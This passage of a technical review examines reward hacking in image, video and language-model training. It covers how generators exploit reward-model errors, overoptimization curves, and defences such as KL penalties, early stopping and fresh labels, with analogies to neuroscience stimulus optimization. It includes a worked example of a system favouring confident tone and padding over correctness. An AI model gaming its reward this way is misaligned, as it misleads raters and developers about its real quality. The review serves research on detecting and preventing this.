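The team also trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text. The older methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, both raised the text-accuracy score from 0.566 to about 0.845, but PickScore fell from 0.865 to 0.837 with DanceGRPO and 0.855 with FlowGRPO. The team's method, which also continues ordinary training on a fixed set of pictures, raised text accuracy to 0.823 and kept PickScore at 0.865. Voters preferred its pictures to DanceGRPO's by 53 percentage points and to FlowGRPO's by 22. Voters didn't compare the older methods' pictures with the original generator's, so the votes alone don't show that training with those methods made the pictures worse.

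In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and the resulting pictures tended to be oversaturated. When they trained on another predictor, UnifiedReward, that predictor's score rose steadily while the pictures became unnaturally dark. The team also tested how well pictures followed 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, by having the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro check each requirement. After training on HPSv2, the overall score on this test fell from 61.30 to 58.77, and the style score from 83.90 to 75.20.

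Scores from PickScore, ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic quality all rose slightly in the same experiment. None of these predictors had been used in training, so a developer might have taken the agreement between their scores as proof that the pictures were better. Yuan and colleagues had seen something similar when 14 networks gave matching results for altered faces that didn't fool monkeys or people. Preference predictors are often built on the same pretrained network and trained on similar data, and they may all give higher scores to saturated colours.

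Hacking varies in degree and doesn't happen in every run. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro model on HPS, its realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 0.547 to 0.475, while its aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. Both scores rose for the smaller model, perhaps because its pictures were much less realistic to begin with.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compared four methods that use the reward's gradient to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. On one set of prompts, AlignProp raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. ReFL raised HPS much further, to 34.95, and also raised PickScore, to 21.96. A large increase in the trained score is therefore not itself a sign of hacking, and how training produces the increase also matters.

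### Proposed explanations

#### A frozen reward model and a changing generator

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoRe* that reward hacking occurs because developers usually stop updating the reward model before they start training the generator. The generator then changes until its output no longer resembles anything in the reward model's training data. The team studied a reward model that scores a video generator's internal codes without turning them into visible frames. With no other constraint on training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

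A second run also continued ordinary training on real videos, which slowed the decline:

| Training step | Predicted reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Subject consistency probably rose because a subject that barely moves is easy to keep consistent. The generated videos also grew more alike, as the explanation predicts. But the reward model already scored generated videos above real ones before training began (0.666 against 0.551), so some of its errors were already present, and the generator didn't have to change much to exploit them.

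The team's remedy is to refit part of the reward model as the generator changes, with ten updates for every update of the generator. If $x$ is a newly generated video, $x^+$ a real video that people preferred and $x^-$ a real video of low quality, the new loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(x) - r(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(x^-) - r(x^+)}\big).$$

The second term keeps the model from learning only to tell real videos from generated ones. After 600 steps, the amount of motion was 86.72, though image quality had still fallen to 64.40. With refitting but without the other restraints that *CoRe* places on the generator, motion fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750.

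Guo and colleagues also refitted their model every day, but with new recordings from the monkey. *CoRe* collects no new human judgements and assumes that a preferred real video is better than the generator's current output. This limits the damage, but it could also train the reward model to undervalue generated videos that people would prefer to the real ones. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses a similar approach for still pictures, updating the reward model and the generator in turn with a set of high-quality reference images.

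#### Tiny differences magnified

*Pref-GRPO* points to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores as a cause of reward hacking. Suppose four pictures score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 2 and 3. The generator's update is equally large in both cases, even if the tiny differences in the first are only the predictor's errors.

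They replace each score with a win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that a second AI model judges to be worse. This method scored 69.46 on their prompt-following test, compared with 63.62 for the best ordinary reward. Smaller magnification may not be the reason. If the judge ranks four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The improvement may instead come from a judge that ranks similar pictures more accurately. Computing win rates from the original scores would separate the two effects.

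He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *GARDO* by leaving out the division. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and position. Training lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.70 to 6.73 with the division and to 6.91 without it, so the division accounted for only about 6 per cent of the loss. The division might matter more when training on a preference predictor that gives similar pictures nearly identical scores.

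#### Ceilings that differ by prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that the highest score a good picture can get depends on the prompt. They made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed clearly between prompts. If a good picture of a plain grey wall can score at most 0.6 and one of a sunset can reach 0.9, a generator that keeps pushing the wall's score towards 0.9 can succeed only by gaming the score, for example by adding a glowing sky.

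The argument is sensible, but the paper attributes the problem to the constant target $C$ in the loss $C - r(x)$, and a constant has no effect on the gradient. The target would matter in a squared loss, $(C - r(x))^2$, which has the largest gradient for the prompts furthest below the target. With the simpler loss, the problem is that training keeps pushing the reward up even for a prompt that has reached its ceiling.

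The team's full method estimates the attainable scores, or ceilings, for each prompt, moves the generator's pictures towards them, and drops unreliable reward models. Ten annotators preferred its pictures to the original generator's in 76 per cent of comparisons. Two simpler methods that used the prompt-specific ceilings improved all four predicted scores at once for 13.7 and 10.8 per cent of pictures, against 12.4 to 13.4 per cent for methods with a global target. The ceilings alone therefore explain little of the full method's success.

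#### Steep slopes in the reward

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial perturbation. They define a reward model's sharpness as the drop in score after the worst small change to a picture:

$$r(x) - \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta).$$

As they trained a generator on HPSv2, PickScores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher (correlation −0.80). This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. Their training experiment is more convincing. When AlignProp maximized the score that remained after small harmful changes to the picture and to the generator's weights, PickScore rose to 21.53 instead of falling to 20.21. The HPS score also rose further, to 32.02. This method leaves the reward model unchanged, so it takes less work than making the predictor robust.

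### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of how a true score rises and falls come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far training had moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

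where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model produces outputs that the old one would rarely have produced. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, they found that the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

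The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true score peaks at $d = 2.5$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The second curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The predicted score generally kept rising after the true score peaked. Larger reward models and more training data produced higher peaks.

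The "true" score came from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, not from people. This model labelled the data for training smaller reward models, then scored the results of optimizing against them. This made thousands of measurements practical, but the curves describe the gap between two models. An answer that both models scored highly counted as a success even if a person would have judged it to be bad.

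Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reduced the decline in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by optimizing a cautious combination of several reward models, though they again used a model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

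Image generators don't necessarily follow the same formulas. When Ba and colleagues trained one on CLIP alone, its CLIP score had risen by 3.4 per cent at step 200, while its HPS and HP scores had fallen by less than 0.1 per cent. By the end of training, at step 400, CLIP was up 7.3 per cent, but HPS was down 2.8 per cent and HP was down 4.4 per cent.

### The KL penalty

The standard defence is to subtract the KL divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

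$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the constant in Gao's curves. The best possible generator for this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

which is the balance that guided diffusion strikes between a natural-image prior and a predicted response, with $\gamma = 1/\beta$.

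The result can be very sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose the original generator makes a garish kind of picture once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. The ideal trained generator makes such pictures about 5 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 96 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. *DeRaDiff* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained with different penalties, with severe hacking at a penalty strength of 250, moderate hacking at 500 and mild hacking at 750, on that method's scale.

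He and colleagues measured what the penalty costs. All the trained generators in this table had 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures only | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| The same, with a bonus for diversity | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

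Diversity is the average difference between pictures made for the same prompt, as measured by a recognition network. The ordinary KL penalty protected both quality and diversity but reduced the GenEval gain by almost half. HPSv3 is itself a preference predictor, so the table contains no direct evidence of what people would think of the pictures.

A KL penalty can lower the final score by much less. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training a generator on PickScore raised its score from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. The generator's ImageReward score was slightly higher with the penalty.

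After an equal number of training steps, however, a penalized generator may look better only because it has made less progress on the trained score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that their KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model. A fairer test compares generators that have reached the same trained score. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) does this because hacking gets worse as training continues. *iADD* (2026) compares diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. In its experiments, a KL penalty reduced hacking, but the paper's own method did better without one.

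The penalty can also fail. Ye and colleagues trained with an unusually strong penalty, and the KL divergence stayed stable, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos. They argue that the penalty relies on the original generator's probabilities for the new generator's output, and that these probabilities are unreliable too when the output is unlike anything the original generator learned from.

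Their method therefore measures the divergence on a fixed set of pictures or videos, which amounts to adding the ordinary diffusion training loss. In the text-writing experiment, its text accuracy was about 0.02 lower than that of the older methods. *Correlated Proxies* makes a related change outside image generation. It penalizes differences in which situations a system ends up in, rather than in the probabilities of its individual actions, and the true reward could then rise without hacking.

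### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each picture, they calculate $w$, the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats. They do this for the trained score $r$ and for two auxiliary predictors, $r_1$ and $r_2$, then take the difference:

$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big].$$

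A picture that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the trained score but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two has $U = 0.70$. The program penalizes roughly the 10 per cent of pictures with the highest $U$. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress.

With this method, GenEval reached 0.95, as high as without any penalty, and HPSv3 fell much less than it did without one. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 higher, though. Part of the improvement in the last row of the table comes from the diversity bonus, which gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

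The auxiliary predictors can't reveal an error they share with the trained score. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiment, scores from ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor both rose while the pictures followed their prompts less well. The auxiliary predictors used by He and colleagues are of the same two kinds. Moving the reference model removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift. When He and colleagues extended training on text accuracy from 600 to 1,400 steps, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

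### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before the pictures deteriorate. Ye and colleagues cut training from 256 rounds to 128 for their main comparison because by round 256 both older methods had become worse than the untrained generator. They also had to slow training for their largest model. Stopping early gives up any real improvement that would come later, and there may be no ideal moment to stop. In Su and colleagues' run with a frozen reward model, a fifth of the motion had disappeared by step 500, when the predicted reward had barely risen.

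The developer also needs a way to notice the deterioration, since the score used in training won't reveal it. Ye and colleagues suggest watching the ordinary diffusion loss. In their experience, most of the output is hacked if this loss rises by more than 10 per cent. Ba and colleagues instead have GPT-4o inspect sample pictures at intervals. If GPT-4o detects a collapse, the program removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier copy of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 test samples, and the checks added only 0.4 per cent to the cost of training. For defects as visible as extra limbs and garish colours, a developer could also ask a few people to look at the pictures every hundred steps.

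## Whether the lesson carries over to reward models

Optimized images can exploit the errors of an encoding model, so it is tempting to conclude that AI systems will exploit the errors of a reward model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neuroscientists and AI developers both optimize a generator's output against a predictor, which they have fitted to a limited set of human or animal responses.
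2. Such a predictor makes large errors on inputs unlike its fitting data.
3. A strong search reaches inputs of that kind.
4. So a system trained on a reward model will exploit its errors in the same way.

All three premises are roughly true, but each is open to a reasonable objection, and together these objections make "in the same way" harder to defend.

### One brain region and a whole judgement

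The two predictors have different targets, which is a problem for the first premise. An encoding model predicts the response of a neuron or a brain region, while a reward model predicts a judgement that involves many regions, memory and reasoning. A picture can excite the FFA and be absurd in every other respect. A person comparing two pictures can mark one down for an extra arm, an ugly colour or a missing object, so a human judgement should be harder to exploit than a neuron.

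That is probably right about the judgement itself, $f$, but the argument is about the predictor, $\hat f$. A reward model reduces the judgement to one number, and the richer the judgement, the more of it the model can fail to capture. People easily notice extra limbs, yet Hong and colleagues found that HPS scored clean pictures above damaged ones barely more often than chance. So a whole judgement may leave a smaller gap between $f$ and $V$ than a neuron's firing does, but a larger gap between $\hat f$ and $f$.

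Neurons also adapt and electrodes move, so part of the shortfall in the brain experiments could come from a change in the recording instead of an exploited error. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues found a large shortfall even with a simulated monkey, whose "neurons" were network units that don't adapt or drift. Human ratings are noisy too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. They fitted the reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

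### Sentences chosen to excite the language network

Many stimuli chosen with an encoding model did excite the brain when researchers measured the response, which counts against the second premise. The successes include images shown to mice, monkeys and people, but the most relevant success used text, because developers use RLHF mainly on language models.

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) studied the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain areas that respond to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the responses to each sentence across the network's left-hemisphere areas and across the five people, then used ridge regression to predict this average from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an older language model. On held-out sentences,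 predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

The researchers next ran the encoding model on about 1.8 million sentences from existing text. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive sentences") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress sentences"). "Turin loves me not, nor will" is a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" is a suppress sentence. New participants read both kinds along with ordinary sentences from the original set.

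| Measured response, compared with ordinary sentences | Three people, sentences in mixed order | Four other people, sentences grouped by kind |
|---|---|---|
| Drive sentences | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| Suppress sentences | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The sizes differ a lot between the two designs, but both produced the predicted order in people whose data were not used to fit the model. The model also ranked individual sentences fairly well. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.62 across all 1,500 sentences in the first design. Their model reached 0.43, or 69 per cent of that limit. For the ordinary sentences alone, it reached 77 per cent of the limit, so including sentences with extreme predictions reduced accuracy only slightly.

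This search was mild, however, because every drive sentence came from existing text, so the program could benefit only from errors in those 1.8 million sentences. The researchers also tried a stronger search, in which a program used gradients to rewrite random sentences, and tested the results on two people. Sentences rewritten to raise the prediction drew a response 57 per cent above that for ordinary sentences, but sentences rewritten to lower it did not reduce the response. Tuckute and colleagues think this is probably because many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words, which were missing from the data used to fit the model.

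Even the 57 per cent rise may come partly from the rewriting itself. Gradient edits probably make a sentence odd whether they raise or lower the predicted response, and the same study found that moderately odd sentences excite the language network more than plain ones. Comparing the two rewritten sets with each other would help separate the effect of the target from that of the editing.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) kept their search close to ordinary text by using short English descriptions as an intermediate step. They fitted encoding models to three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories. For each of 17 voxels per person, a language model summarized the phrases with the highest predicted responses in a description such as "food preparation". It then wrote stories in which each paragraph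 featured one voxel's description.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations, while the estimated ceiling for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7. Antonello and colleagues also tried several other ways of producing the text, including steering a language model's internal representations, but all worked less well. They checked beforehand that the generated text raised the predicted response, but warn that this doesn't guarantee an effect in the brain.

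The second premise is therefore too simple. A predictor can be right about the direction of an effect well outside its fitting data and still be wrong about its size. Getting the direction right may be enough for a reward model to improve the output at first, which fits the common pattern in which true quality rises before it falls.

### Optimizing one image and training a whole system

Developers can also avoid a strong search by stopping early, adding a KL penalty or picking the best of a few outputs. This is a fair objection to the third premise, but developers have to keep making that choice, and they can't tell from the predicted score when to stop.

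RLHF can also do more damage than a search for a single image, because what an image generator learns from one prompt can affect its output for others. If it learns that saturated colours raise its score, its pictures for thousands of other prompts may become saturated too. A search that finds a texture that fools an FFA model doesn't have this effect, since the next search has to find the texture again.

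On the other hand, training strongly favours tricks that work across many prompts. Suppose one trick adds 0.5 to the score for each of 10,000 prompts, and another adds 5 for only one of them. The first raises the average score by 0.5 and the second by 0.0005. We should therefore expect broad habits, such as garish colours, more often than patterns that depend on the exact pixels of one picture. Broad habits are usually easier for people to notice.

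Text also differs from images in how finely it can be changed. A program can alter every pixel of a photograph by an invisible amount, and image models are very sensitive to such changes, but it can't alter words that slightly. The output can still be strange, as the rewritten sentences that resembled word lists show. Errors in text can also be harder to spot. Anyone can see that a picture has garish colours, but finding a false statement in a fluent paragraph may take an hour of checking.

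Unlike a neuron, which only responds, a person can reject a bad output, and this can limit the harm from reward hacking. But rejecting an output doesn't correct the reward model unless someone records the rejection and uses it in training. If a system produces far more output than people can inspect, they will also fail to reject most of its errors.

Because of these differences, we can't use the brain experiments to predict how much a particular reward model will overestimate, or how soon the true score will fall. The measured overoptimization curves are much better evidence for that. The brain experiments are more useful as a source of methods, because neuroscientists have worked out how to search for images both with a predictor and without one.

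### Direct search and search through a substitute

Xiao and Kreiman compare the two kinds of brain experiment to two ways of attacking a network whose weights are hidden. Closed-loop evolution is like trying inputs on the network itself, since every image's score comes from the neuron. Optimizing through an encoding model is like training a substitute model, attacking that, and hoping that the attack transfers to the original network.

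A fitted substitute allows unlimited queries, and its gradients make the search efficient. The direct method avoids a substitute's extrapolation errors but needs a new measurement for every image. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two, and Guo and colleagues did so by refitting their model to new recordings each day.

The direct method in RLHF would be to have a person judge every output. Christiano and colleagues say this is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their raters took about 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At 4 seconds each, a million comparisons would take more than 1,100 hours. With a reward model, they asked for human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour.

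A reward model may be worth having even when fresh human choices are available. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried updating a language model directly from each new batch of choices, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than training on a fixed set of choices but clearly worse than their method with a reward model.

One likely reason is that a reward model makes each of the rater's choices more useful for training. In their method, the language model writes sixteen responses to a prompt and the rater compares only two of them. The reward model then scores all sixteen, and training can use the best and the worst.

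### Fresh labels during training

Developers can combine the two methods by collecting new human choices as the system changes, so the reward model keeps learning from the system's latest outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as effective but slow and expensive.

Christiano and colleagues trained a system while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model learned from their choices. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

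*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the benefit over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest version of a small language model generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A large "gold" reward model, used in place of human raters, selected the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a much smaller reward model to these choices and used it to train the language model.

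In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the language model to a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences. The best results came from fitting the reward model to the choices from all rounds, so some of the improvement was due to more data. But the gold score also improved when the researchers kept the amount of data constant by using only the newest choices, so labelling the current system's own answers evidently helped too.

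The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original language model in every round. When they continued from a model that had learned to exploit an earlier reward model, a better reward model often didn't fix the problem. An experimenter who refits an encoding model avoids this, since the next image search can start again from noise.

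Asghari and colleagues refreshed the labels much more often, updating both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method did as well as training on a fixed set of 200,000. They project that a million choices would match a billion in a fixed set, but this extrapolates far beyond anything they tested.

Fresh labels may not account for the whole tenfold saving, because the method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to decide which responses to compare. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues had earlier asked people about the clips on which several reward models' predictions differed most, and in some tasks this made performance worse.

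Fresh labels didn't guarantee stable training either. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a certain number of batches. Their training signal for a response was originally

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers it to the other response in the pair. Adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, to make the signal $p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, prevented the collapse. The collapse may not have been reward hacking, but it shows that up-to-date labels don't prevent every failure.

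In a smaller comparison, *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained language models either on a fixed set of preferences or on preferences between their own responses. Models trained on the fixed set improved and then got worse, while the performance of those trained on their own responses was more stable. For the larger of the two models, though, training on its own responses only matched the best result from the fixed set, so stopping the fixed-set training at the right moment would have worked about as well.

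### Images guided by EEG

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, tried to guide images with measurements from people's brains while they were watching. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap and fast, but the recordings are noisy. The program looks for an image $x$ with a high score

$$s(x) = \cos\big(E(b(x)),\, y\big),$$

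where $b(x)$ is the EEG response to the image, $E$ is a network that turns the response into a list of features, and $y$ is the list of features the program is aiming for. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Most of the paper's results come from simulations, in which networks fitted to existing recordings from ten people predict $b(x)$ and no one looks at the new images. The predictions correlated with real EEG at 0.28 to 0.34, depending on the network, against a noise ceiling of about 0.39. The simulated loop contains only predicted responses, although Li and colleagues call the whole system closed-loop.

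| Task | Source of the feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target among 600 images | Simulated EEG | Similarity to the target's features rose |
| Generate images like a target | Simulated EEG | Similarity rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step |
| Match a memorized picture | EEG from ten people | Participants' similarity ratings rose |
| Make images more pleasant | Participants' ratings, without EEG | Average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 |

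The 0.85 figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from each run's best step. More than half of the rise had happened by the first step, when the average was 0.74.

Only the memory task used measured brain activity to choose the images. Each person spent a minute memorizing a picture, then looked at other images for five seconds each. The program used the person's EEG to choose which images to show next. Participants also rated how closely each image resembled the memorized one, but the program didn't use these ratings.

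The ratings rose over ten steps, and the EEG scores correlated with them. The correlation is less convincing than it sounds, because Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten people for poor recordings without documenting a numerical threshold. Repeating the task with shuffled EEG would also help show whether people give higher ratings later in a session for other reasons.

The experiment is well designed in one respect, because the ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the EEG score. It needs one because, as Li and colleagues point out, different images can produce similar EEG responses. The program could therefore get a perfect score with the wrong picture, and recording the EEG again would only confirm that the responses match.

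### Why fresh measurements can't close the second gap

Each new measurement of an output equals $f$ plus some noise. If the noise averages to zero, enough measurements of the current outputs will bring $\hat f$ close to $f$ for those outputs, provided the model is flexible enough. But the measurements contain no information about where $f$ and $V$ differ.

Two developers could use the same raters and training method but have different goals. One wants answers that the raters like, so $V = f$, while the other wants correct answers, even when the raters are wrong about what is correct. Both will collect the same labels, fit the same reward model and train the same system. If the system gets worse at what the second developer wants, she will never learn this from the labels, however often she refreshes them.

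A small example shows both gaps. Suppose an answer has correctness $q$, confidence of tone $t$ and padding $p$. The raters' judgement is $f = q + t$, but the developer wants only correctness, so $V = q$. Padding hardly varied in the first set of answers, and the reward model has wrongly learned $\hat f = q + t + 3p$.

Training soon produces heavily padded answers. New labels show that the raters don't value padding, and refitting corrects the reward model to $\hat f = q + t$. Suppose the system has three units of effort, and each unit can add either one point of correctness or two points of confident tone.

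| How the system spends its effort | Predicted score, $\hat f$ | Raters' judgement, $f$ | What the developer wants, $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on correctness | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All on tone | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The system will optimize only for tone. The raters will give these answers the 6 that the reward model predicted, so each new round of labels will make the developer more confident in the reward model.

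The experiments on fresh labels can't detect this problem because, in each one, a single reward model both provided the labels and evaluated the final result. Wolf and colleagues used the gold reward model, and Asghari and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on real human choices. Since $V$ equals $f$ by construction in both experiments, they show only how well fresh labels close the first gap.

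Even if Tuckute and colleagues scanned hundreds more people and could predict almost perfectly which sentences excite the language network, the sentences that excite it most would probably still be odd. The measured response was highest for sentences that people rated as moderately grammatical and plausible. An experimenter who took a strong response as a sign of good writing would therefore choose worse sentences as her predictions improved.

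Antonello and colleagues looked for text that would excite the parahippocampal place area more than two other place-selective regions. The description "unappetizing foods" worked, and the measured difference was highly significant. This result helps tell the three regions apart, but it doesn't show that the place area exists to detect bad food.

A developer can reduce the second gap only with information that the usual ratings lack, such as tests of whether code works or judgements from experts who have time to check an answer. If these judgements become part of the training labels, they change $f$, and the system may learn to exploit whatever the experts miss. Keeping some expert checks out of training avoids this and gives the developer a separate estimate of $V$. Experts can check only a few answers, so it makes sense to include many with the highest predicted scores, where optimization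 is most likely to have found a mistake.
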